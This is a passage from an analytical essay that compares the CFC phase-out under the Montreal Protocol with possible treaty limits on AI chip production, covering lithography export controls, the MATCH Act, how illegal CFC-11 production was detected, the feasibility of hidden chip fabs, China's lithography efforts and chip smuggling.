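Chip suppliers would also lose far more expected growth under a freeze than CFC producers stood to lose. DuPont expected CFC production to grow by several percent a year. AI computing power has been growing far faster, and suppliers are building plants because they expect rapid growth to continue. A freeze could leave some of those plants idle.

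### Could a cap raise profits?

Producers can gain from a limit on output if it lets them charge more. Maxwell and Briscoe note that outsiders might have seen DuPont's proposed limit as a way to prop up the price of a product that was performing poorly. If the cost of making each unit stays the same, the price rise that keeps total profit unchanged is:

price rise needed = profit margin × cut ÷ (1 − cut)

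A producer's margin is the share of the price left after paying to make the unit. If its output falls by half, it has to raise its price by the same percentage as its margin to earn the same total profit. A CFC producer with a margin of 10 percent would need to charge 10 percent more, while Nvidia, with a margin of 83 percent, would need to charge 83 percent more.

Whether customers would pay depends partly on how much competition there was before. Competing companies usually produce more than would maximize their combined profit, so a government cap can raise their profits as an illegal cartel would. This fits the CFC producers, which had too many plants and could not raise prices. A company without competitors can already choose its most profitable price, so forcing it to sell less should reduce its profit. Nvidia is between the two because its customers can design their own chips. A cap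 that also covered Google's and Amazon's chips would give Nvidia more freedom to raise prices.

ASML may be an exception. It has no competitor in EUV machines, and Dylan Patel thinks it could charge much higher margins. On his figures, EUV machines account for about 2.4 percent of the cost of an AI data centre. If ASML's margin were half the price of each machine and a treaty halved its sales, a 50 percent price rise would keep its total profit the same and add only about 1.2 percent to the cost of a data centre. ASML might therefore lose little from a moderate cap.

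Memory prices jumped this year because demand rose faster than supply, which shows how much buyers will pay when supply is short. A cap on a product in such demand could raise prices in a similar way.

A complete halt would still not appeal to the companies, because they would have nothing left to sell at the higher price. ASML could keep its service business only if the halt allowed servicing.

The way governments divide a cap among companies also helps some and hurts others. The EPA based CFC permits on each company's output in 1986, which favoured established producers. Applied to accelerators, the same rule would help Nvidia if it is losing market share and hurt Google if its share is growing. It would protect TSMC from Rapidus, which has no past output to count. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that such differences allow coalitions of "the green and the greedy", in which companies that expect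 to profit from a rule support it alongside people who want it for the public good.

Governments can take back some of the gain by auctioning permits or taxing windfall profits, as Congress did with CFCs. But the more they take, the less reason a company has to support the cap.

### Is there a substitute to sell?

DuPont could give up CFCs because it had something else to sell. The nearest equivalent might be an accelerator with built-in verification, which can report its location or how much computing it has done. If a treaty allowed only these chips, data centres would have to replace their older ones. As with DuPont's substitutes, regulation would create the market, and the first company with a secure design would have an advantage.

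The replacements for CFCs did much less damage than CFCs did. HCFC-123, for example, had less than 2 percent of the ozone-depleting potential of CFC-12. But an AI chip with verification can do the same calculations as one without it. Verification would help governments enforce rules on how people use chips, or a ceiling on total computing power, but it would not reduce the computing power available. Replacing the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips would also require a lot of new production, which a limit on production is meant to prevent.

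Such chips could therefore help companies accept a treaty that monitors AI computing, but they would not compensate a company for selling fewer chips.

Some buyers might also refuse chips that can be tracked or shut down remotely. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips had these features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or back doors, and should not have them. A government may care a great deal whether its data centres send information to a foreign government, while refrigerator owners had little reason to care which coolant was inside.

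### Joint controls on lithography exports

Governments can overrule companies that do not want a limit, and they have done so repeatedly with exports to China. CSET made an early case for acting together, arguing that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could keep China dependent on imported AI chips by jointly controlling lithography equipment. These were the main steps:

| Date | Government | What it did |
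|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Began withholding licences for EUV exports to China |
| October 2022 | United States | Controlled exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | United States, Netherlands, Japan | Reached an unpublished understanding on further controls |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Required licences for the newest immersion DUV machines |
| July 2023 | Japan | Required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
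| October 2023 | United States | Claimed authority over some older Dutch immersion machines |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Took over the licensing of those older machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Extended its controls to more foreign-made equipment |

The rules separate newer immersion machines from older ones by how precisely each machine lines up a new pattern with the one beneath it. The Dutch controls of 2023 covered machines with an error of 1.5 nanometres or less. The American rule that October added those with an error of up to 2.4 nanometres, if the buyer was making advanced chips.

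The United States needed its allies because its own controls had put American companies at a disadvantage. Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition tools, suffered most. In return, the Netherlands wanted the Americans to stop selling tools that helped Chinese chipmakers manage without EUV.

Chinese buyers stockpiled machines before the Dutch controls took full effect. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November, under licences that allowed deliveries until January 2024. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023. American officials complained, and the Dutch government revoked some of the licences. Even so, China accounted for 70 percent of immersion sales in 2024. A treaty that announced its limits well in advance could prompt similar stockpiling.

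### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

American export law covers some goods made abroad as well as exports from the United States. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25 percent. In October 2023, the United States reduced that share to zero for the older immersion machines, so any controlled American content was enough to require a licence.

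The foreign direct product rule can apply to goods with no American parts. It covers products that a foreign company makes with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made with such technology or software. If a machine assembled in the Netherlands contains a control chip that a foundry made with American tools, the United States can claim authority over the whole machine because of that chip, depending on how the rule defines the link. Almost all modern chips depend on American software or equipment at some stage, so a broad version of the rule can cover nearly any chipmaking machine. The United States relies on the same kind of link to control South Korean HBM.

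The rule works because foreign companies need access to American suppliers and markets. In 2020, after the United States applied it to Huawei, TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, even though Taiwan had not banned the trade. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a company that defied the rule could lose access to American technology, pay fines or even have assets seized. ASML, for example, could lose the light source that Cymer makes in San Diego.

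The December 2024 version covered chipmaking equipment but largely exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. It still applied to ASML machines re-exported from other countries.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026 and now before Congress, would largely end that exemption for allies that do not match American rules. The bill aims to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that they cannot build themselves, according to the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Ricketts Introduce MATCH Act* (2026).

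The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) sets out the following process:

1. Within 90 days, American agencies list the chokepoint equipment and the plants that make advanced chips in China and other "countries of concern".
2. American diplomats ask allies to control sales of that equipment to those countries, refuse nearly all licences for the listed plants, and require licences for servicing machines there.
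3. After 240 days, with one possible extension of 60 days, the agencies certify that all the allies have complied or name those that have not.
4. The Commerce Department imposes American controls on equipment from the countries named. It can lift them if a country adopts equivalent rules, but must restore them if that country later weakens its rules.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The version its sponsors introduced gave allies only 150 days. The act would expire after five years.

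The servicing rules could work faster than the sales rules. They might also provide the first public evidence of how long a fab can run without ASML's help, though only for DUV machines.

ASML opposes the bill. In October its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines, as Zhang (2026) reported in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*. ASML also has a more immediate reason to object, because it expects about 20 percent of this year's sales to come from China.

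The Dutch government objects mainly to American control over Dutch exports. Its ministers had travelled to Washington twice by June (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the foreign ministry called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

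Sjoerdsma was also working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill. If it passes, the Dutch government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and to ask the United States not to enforce it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters.

According to CSIS, the Netherlands might prefer quiet negotiation because China can punish one country for controls that several have agreed on. EU members still run their own export controls, so retaliation may fall on a single member. In late 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut Honda plants in Mexico. CSIS also says that the Netherlands and Japan cannot impose controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement,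 a group of countries that coordinates export controls. That seems too strong, because both governments introduced national controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip export bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The MATCH Act was still not law two days later, when The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, would appeal directly to Congress.

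### Does having ASML give the Netherlands leverage?

Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials who had worked on the negotiations of 2022 to 2024. The interviews supported the view that, without American pressure, the Netherlands would not have controlled exports of immersion lithography machines when it did. One former American official said that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to".

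Some evidence pointed the other way. The United States restricted its own companies first, and officials described this as a way to win Dutch support. The Netherlands then had months to introduce its controls, during which ASML kept shipping machines. Interviewees also credited the Dutch with a small but expert team, close cooperation with ASML, and the personal involvement of Prime Minister Mark Rutte.

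Dylan concludes that most of this leverage was illusory. The two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected the controls to slow Chinese chipmaking. It could also have used the foreign direct product rule, which one official called a "pistol on the table", from the start. Officials said it held back mainly because the Biden administration was committed to its alliances, though some also worried that allies would design American parts out of their products. None of the former American officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

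A Dutch threat to withhold EUV machines would have been hard to believe, because it would have hurt ASML as well as the United States. The Americans could have responded by withholding the light source or by putting pressure on the Netherlands over finance or defence. Dylan suggests that a smaller country has leverage only if the larger power can't easily replace what the smaller country controls, the larger power would lose more from a cutoff, and the smaller country can withstand retaliation for long enough.

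This is a small study of one negotiation, and Dylan doesn't give the number of interviewees. Former American officials may also prefer not to admit that a small ally constrained them. But their account fits the order of events, in which the United States repeatedly moved first and the Netherlands followed.

If Dylan is right, the Netherlands would probably join a limit on chipmaking equipment that the United States wanted, but could hardly impose one that the United States opposed. That weakens the idea that Europe could use ASML to hold back AI development. The EU as a whole could withstand more pressure than the Netherlands alone, but its members would first have to agree to accept the consequences.

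### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed a general theory of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks often form around a few hubs because hubs are efficient. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and institutions capable of using that authority, can gather information from what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

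One of their main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

Proposed AI treaties would use the chokepoint effect to halt chip production, or the panopticon effect to track chips from the factory. TSMC can already see from its orders which companies are having accelerators made. Suppliers would give up less under tracking than under a halt, since they could keep selling.

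One objection is that states lose this power by using it. CSIS argues that each new restriction gives China another reason to replace Western equipment, and that the less equipment Western companies sell there, the less their governments can threaten to withhold.

Another objection is that companies may not cooperate. In "Wars without Gun Smoke" (2023), Ling Chen and Miles Evers argue that as a rising power catches up with a dominant one, the dominant country's most valuable companies tend to oppose their own government's restrictions because they bear the costs. Although ASML is not American, it has reacted similarly to American restrictions.

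Another problem, described in Dylan's interviews, is that hubs depend on one another. The Netherlands has legal authority over ASML, but the United States has authority over technology that ASML needs. The number of states that could act independently is therefore smaller than the number with an indispensable supplier.

### Denying a rival and limiting oneself

The export controls show that several governments can restrict chipmaking equipment together, but the controls limit only what China and a few other countries can buy. They did not require the United States, the Netherlands or Japan to make or use fewer advanced chips, whereas the Montreal Protocol required its members to reduce their own production and consumption of CFCs.

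Countries that deny this technology to China lose less than they would under a general limit. ASML loses Chinese customers, but other chipmakers already want more EUV machines than it can build. American AI companies gain an advantage over Chinese ones. Under a general limit, American companies would give up more than anyone, because they design nearly all accelerators and own most of the world's AI computing power.

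The ability to deny chips to a rival can make a shared limit less attractive. Suppose each of two countries gains 10 from its own AI chips and loses 6 because the other has them. Without limits, each is 4 better off. If the first country can cut off the second and loses 1 by doing so, it ends up 9 better off. If both instead give up their chips under a treaty, each gains only the value it places on being safer. The first country would have to value that safety at more than 4 to prefer the treaty to having no limits, and at more than 9 to prefer it to cutting off its rival.

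If the second country learned to replace half of the chips it had lost, the first country's gain from denial would fall from 9 to 6, and the treaty would look better to that country. But by then it would have less control over the supply. Chokepoints may therefore work best for enforcing a limit when the country that controls them has the least desire for one.

The United States could press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their exports, but no other country could put comparable pressure on the United States, so a general limit would need American support from the start. CSIS describes current American policy as nearly the opposite, since the administration wants other countries to adopt American AI technology and buy American chips.

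The history of CFCs suggests one way this could change. The United States restricted CFC aerosols on its own in 1978, and its companies later wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules. The MATCH Act has a similar origin, because American chip toolmakers had lost Chinese sales that foreign companies could still make. If the United States limited accelerators at home, Nvidia might want a treaty that also covered Huawei.

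China would need a reason to accept such a treaty after years as the target of export controls. In July 2026 it denounced the proposed American restrictions as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Developing countries had a similar complaint about the CFC phase-out, because industrialised countries had used most of the CFCs and owned the technology to replace them. In 1990 the industrialised countries agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, and promised to make the technology easier to obtain. A comparable offer to China might have to include some of the chips and machines now under export controls.

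## Could production move elsewhere or be hidden?

China would have little reason to accept a limit if it could make enough chips without the countries that now control the supply. A limit would also fail if people could make chips in secret. Both problems arose with CFCs. New producers appeared in countries outside the treaty. After 2012, illegal producers, at least some of them in China, operated for about five years before scientists reported the emissions.

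### Why CFC production could spread

Producers make CFC-11 by reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride in a liquid containing an antimony catalyst. Each tonne takes about 1.2 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and 0.17 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride, according to TEAP (2019), the panel that advises the Protocol's members on technology. A plant that makes HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, can switch to CFCs in about a week.

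CFC plants could also be small. Under a 1999 agreement, China dismantled 14 plants with a combined capacity of about 22,500 tonnes a year, an average of about 1,600 tonnes each. In 1986, DuPont's American plants together made about a hundred times that average.

The Protocol tried to stop production from moving by restricting non-members' access to trade and technology. McDonald notes two exceptions that made these rules easier to defend. A country that kept to the limits without joining could continue trading with members, and members could still give non-members technology for recycling CFCs or using less of them. The rules may have had some effect before they applied. In November 1987, two months after governments signed the treaty, Taiwan removed eight CFCs from a list of chemicals it was encouraging its industries to make.

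Money mattered at least as much as trade. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after industrialised countries had promised to help pay for the change. The resulting fund paid to end production in seven countries: Argentina, China, India, Mexico, North Korea, Romania and Venezuela. It released the money in stages, and independent auditors generally had to confirm that a closing plant's reactors, distillation towers and control equipment could never be used again.

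China received $150 million to close its CFC plants. A single new TSMC fab can cost $25 billion, so buying out a country's chip industry in the same way would be far more expensive.

### How scientists found the illegal CFC-11

By 2010 nearly all legal production of CFC-11 had ended. The gas breaks down slowly in the stratosphere, so the amount in the air should have fallen at a predictable rate, apart from leaks from old foam and equipment:

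amount next year = amount this year × e^(−1 ÷ lifetime) + emissions during the year

Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of a CFC with an average lifetime of 52 years. About 95,000 tonnes will break down in a year. If the measured total fell by only 40,000 tonnes, people must have released about 55,000 tonnes that year.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues applied this reasoning to measurements from around the world and published the result in *Nature* in 2018. Annual emissions had been steady at about 54,000 tonnes from 2002 to 2012, then rose by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Old foam could explain the rise only if people had suddenly begun shredding huge amounts of it, and TEAP found no sign of that.

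A second team, led by Matthew Rigby, looked for the source using monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which pick up air from eastern China. The team combined the stations' pollution measurements with wind data to estimate where the emissions came from. In 2019 it reported that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody could locate the rest, because the stations do not cover much of the world.

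Production must have been several times larger than these emissions. TEAP concluded that the CFC-11 had probably gone into insulating foam, which holds at least 3,000 tonnes of the gas for every 1,000 tonnes that escape while the foam is being made. TEAP's most likely scenario required 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new CFC-11 a year, at least a tenth of what the world made at its peak in the late 1980s.

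Foam makers had a motive to go back to CFC-11 because the legal substitute, HCFC-141b, was becoming scarce and expensive as governments phased it out too. A factory could switch back with only slight changes to its recipe. TEAP's experts saw CFC-11 offered at $2,200 a tonne.

### How small were the plants?

The illegal plants that Chinese inspectors closed were small. TEAP describes "micro-scale" plants making 100 to 2,000 tonnes a year in rented premises. They made CFC-11 in batches, stored chemicals in the drums and cylinders they came in, and lacked the pumps, purification and automatic controls of a normal plant. The product was impure but good enough for foam, and a small lorry could carry it.

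Making 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes would have taken between 20 and 700 such plants, so TEAP doubted that they were the only source. Two to four large HCFC-22 plants could have made the same amount, and China had enough spare capacity, but its government told TEAP that it monitored those plants. The panel came to regard this route as unlikely, though still technically possible.

Another clue was the supply of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material that chemical plants unavoidably produce when they make certain common solvents. TEAP estimated that only China had enough spare capacity of this kind to supply production on such a scale.

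Inspections found very little of the gas. Between 2010 and mid-2018, Chinese authorities dealt with 14 cases of illegal CFC-11 production and destroyed about 84 tonnes. A national campaign in August 2018 found two more factories, in Liaoning and Henan, with 30 tonnes. The total of about 114 tonnes is roughly one day's output at the lower end of TEAP's estimate. Legal producers had usually reported illegal plants, because they noticed disturbances in the market, but this source of information largely disappeared once legal production ended.

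Enforcement did work after the scientists published their results. Measurements published in 2021 showed that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

### What would a secret chip plant need?

Nobody has published a design for a secret chip plant, so the figures for staff and power below are only rough.

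| | Illegal CFC plant | EUV machine | Advanced chip plant | HBM line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Simple reactor, drums, cylinders | One machine of about 180 tonnes | Dozens of tools for a trial line, hundreds for a full plant | A memory fab, plus tools for thinning and bonding |
| Staff | A few skilled operators | Specially trained engineers | Hundreds to thousands | Hundreds to thousands |
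| Power | Very little | About a megawatt | Tens of megawatts, often 100 or more | Similar to a chip plant |
| Supplies | Two main chemicals | Tin, hydrogen, masks, new mirrors | Wafers, very pure water, hundreds of chemicals | Much the same, plus base dies |
| Servicing | Hardly any | Constant, from ASML | Frequent, from many toolmakers | Frequent, from many toolmakers |

Even a small secret plant could matter. Suppose a country wants 100,000 processors a year of the H100's size, about eight square centimetres. A wafer has room for about 60. The country would need about 3,700 wafers a year if 45 percent of the processors work, as in the earlier example of an experienced foundry, or about 18,500 if only 9 percent work, as in the example of a newcomer. On Patel's figures, a single EUV machine can print about 29,500 three-nanometre wafers a year, enough in either case.

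The illegal CFC producers could leave out most of a normal plant because their customers accepted an impure product. A chip, however, needs the same thousand or more process steps whether a fab makes a hundred wafers or a million, so even a trial line needs nearly every kind of tool and people who know how to run them. A small plant also gets less practice at finding defects.

Hiding production inside a known plant is more plausible. HCFC-22 plants could switch to CFCs. Similarly, a memory fab can make dies for HBM instead of for laptops, and a foundry can make accelerators instead of phone processors. The building would look the same from outside and use about as much electricity. Ansari notes that monitoring power use could help verify that a fab had shut down, but not what a working fab was making. To determine that, inspectors would have to see the masks, follow the wafers or check where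 the finished chips went.

TEAP considered carbon tetrachloride a good indicator of illegal CFC production. Spare parts for EUV machines and the light-sensitive coatings made for them might similarly indicate hidden chip production, since few companies sell either. A chip treaty would depend much more on tracking such supplies, because distant air-monitoring stations can detect CFC emissions but not new accelerators.

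### Was there an EUV machine in China?

In June 2026, a diplomatic dispute arose over whether China had a hidden EUV machine. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed one could be operating there. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China.

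ASML argued that nobody could move an EUV machine unnoticed, let alone run it, because it is about the size of a school bus and needs constant servicing. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, adds that the machines travel in large cargo planes and take a long time to install and calibrate. Some people in the industry ridiculed the American suspicion.

The US government has published no evidence. Its commerce department did not answer Bloomberg's questions about whether it had any, and officials who spoke anonymously said the information was too sensitive to share. ASML has an interest in denying the claim, but its argument is strong. Nearly all EUV machines belong to five chipmakers, none of them Chinese, and one of those companies would have had to lose a machine worth more than €170 million without anyone reporting it.

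Parts and knowledge can travel more easily than whole machines. Gore-Langton recalls a 2018 American court ruling that a competitor founded by former ASML employees had stolen ASML's secrets. An agreed register of machines, open to inspectors, would probably have settled the June dispute within weeks, but it would not have shown whether somebody was building a copy.

### China's own lithography machines

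Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine that filled most of a factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described it as a prototype that had made no chips. In October, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026).

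The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype of one major part, the light source. Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it produces 15 watts, far short of the about 250 watts that chipmakers needed. The company says 90 percent of the components are Chinese and expects to be selling the source in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031.

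Outside experts are more doubtful. Those consulted for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) did not expect a viable Chinese EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thought the announcements might be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. The dates range from 2028 to after 2036, partly because people mean different things by success. A machine that prints one working chip could come many years before one that prints thousands of wafers a week.

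A government that cared little about cost might not wait for a commercial machine. If everything else worked, which nobody has shown, a machine with a 15-watt source could print about 6 percent as many wafers as one with a 250-watt source. On the assumptions used above for a secret plant, each machine could print enough wafers for perhaps 10,000 to 50,000 large processors a year. The bigger obstacles would be making the mirrors, which only Zeiss has mastered, and keeping the source stable for months at a time.

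China is further along with DUV. Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that by July 2026 China had begun producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use. James puts the rate at five a year, compared with the 130 that ASML can make. The machines are also unproven. Ahn said in October that China had announced a similar DUV machine a few years earlier, but that he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production. James finds Chinese toolmakers much stronger in etching and deposition.

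Another route is to change the chip instead of the machine. The start-up Yuanjiwei plans to make chips comparable to the five-nanometre generation by 2029, without EUV, by building transistors from sheets of material only a few atoms thick. CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026) describes this in its headline as the launch of production, although it is still only a plan.

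### Chinese processors, memory and accelerators

For now, China's advanced chips depend mostly on ASML immersion machines that the country already owns, which SMIC uses to make its seven-nanometre processors. In December 2025, TechInsights found that a Huawei phone chip had been made with a newer SMIC process. That process is denser than seven-nanometre but less dense than the five-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

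SMIC's yield on large AI chips seems to have improved, though it is still low. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that close to 40 percent of Huawei's Ascend processors worked, up from about 20 percent a year before, and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent.

Estimates of how many accelerators Huawei can make differ widely:

- Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.
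- Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading accelerator, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.
- SemiAnalysis estimated the same month that Chinese-made memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of them in 2026.

These are forecasts and plans, not counts of chips shipped. Memory accounts for most of the gap between the last two. An Ascend 910C has two processor dies, so 600,000 of them need 1.2 million dies. With about 80 dies on a wafer and a yield of 40 percent, SMIC would have to process about 3,100 wafers a month. That is small for a foundry, since TSMC's largest sites each process more than 100,000 a month.

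Memory is harder to replace. Each Ascend 910C uses eight HBM stacks, and Huawei had relied on foreign suppliers for them. Chinese buyers obtained roughly 13 million stacks, most of them from Samsung, before American controls took effect in December 2024. SemiAnalysis expected that stock to run out around the end of 2025, and thought that CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, might produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. At the time of that estimate, CXMT was working on HBM3, two generations behind the HBM4 that Samsung and SK hynix now ship. Huawei has also announced its own version of HBM but has not said how much it can make.

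The processors were partly foreign too. CSIS estimated in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million Ascend dies from TSMC through other companies, enough for about a million 910Cs. TSMC had the designs and orders in its own systems but did not recognise the real customer in time. A single foundry makes such purchases easier to trace, but only if somebody checks who is buying.

This table separates what Chinese companies produce from what they have only shown or planned.

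| Layer | In production | Demonstrated or planned |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | None | A prototype without chips; a 15-watt light source |
| Immersion DUV machines | About five a year | Wider commercial use |
| Advanced processors | Seven-nanometre and somewhat denser chips, made with DUV | Five-nanometre-class chips from new materials by 2029 |
| HBM | Volumes uncertain | About 2 million CXMT stacks forecast for 2026 |
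| Accelerators | Huawei's Ascend chips | 600,000 Ascend 910Cs planned for 2026 |

In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared Huawei's and Nvidia's plans. He estimated that Huawei's chips would provide 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's output was growing faster. But if a treaty froze production elsewhere, Huawei's share would rise. Its chips are also easily powerful enough to matter whatever its share, since the draft treaty described earlier would restrict any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s.

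### Smuggled chips

Finished accelerators are much easier to move than the machines that make them. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and doesn't need regular visits from the manufacturer to work.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) noted that this was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips had reached China this way. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export controls.

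Senators from both parties asked about Nvidia's sales to Singapore-based Megaspeed, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating. Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments, and the Justice Department is also investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

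Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,000 chips, far fewer than the middle estimate. Court cases probably reveal only a fraction of the trade, as the Chinese seizures of CFC-11 probably did.

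Smuggling would do less damage to a limit on world production than to an embargo on one country. A smuggled H100 still came from TSMC and counts towards the world total, whereas the illegal CFC-11 was extra production that no government had counted. But smuggling would be a problem for a treaty that required owners to declare their chips, as it is for today's export controls.

Smuggled chips would be hard to find unless someone gathered a great many of them in one place. Ansari describes infrared imaging that can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat. But training BLOOM, an older language model, used an average of only about 150 kilowatts (3,600 kilowatt-hours a day), little more than one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks uses. Power readings alone also cannot distinguish AI from climate simulations, and no published study reports how often they would raise false alarms. Lawmakers also worry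 that Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad without moving any chips.

### New kinds of lithography

ASML's monopoly could also end because of inventions in countries that are not under export controls. The methods below are at very different stages.

Canon sells a nanoimprint machine that stamps patterns as narrow as 14 nanometres. It delivered one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium, in September 2024, and memory makers have tested the method. Dai Nippon Printing, which makes the stamps, announced a stamp with 10-nanometre lines in December 2025 and aims to mass-produce it in 2027. No company is known to make advanced processors in volume with Canon's machine. The stamp touches the wafer directly, so a speck of dust can ruin both the chip and the stamp.

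The American start-up Substrate is trying to print chips with X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light and which it produces with a particle accelerator. In October 2025 it published images of 12-nanometre features and said it hoped to be making chips in its own fabs by 2028. IBM and others worked on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s but gave up, partly because the masks were hard to make. Substrate's images of small test patterns do not show that it can line up dozens of layers or print a whole wafer quickly.

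Other groups want to improve EUV itself. xLight, also American, plans to replace the tin droplets with a free-electron laser, in which magnets make a fast beam of electrons give off light. One such laser could supply several lithography machines. The US government agreed in December 2025 to invest up to $150 million in xLight, which hopes to have a working prototype in 2028. xLight intends to connect its laser to ASML's machines, so the laser would replace Cymer's light source if it worked, but ASML and Zeiss would remain as indispensable as before.

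A Japanese proposal might do more to help newcomers. In 2024 Tsumoru Shintake of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology published a design with far fewer mirrors, which would lose less light. He calculated that it could print 100 wafers an hour with a 20-watt source, and Langdao Silex's prototype is already close to that power. But the design has not been built, and its mirrors would still have to be nearly perfect.

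If one of these methods took a fifth of the market for the finest patterns, the lithography index would fall from 10,000 to 6,800, which would still indicate a very concentrated market. The effect on governments could be larger. If Substrate succeeded, the United States could make advanced chips without Dutch machines or German mirrors, and if nanoimprint succeeded, Japan could too. Either country could then get around a Dutch or German halt.
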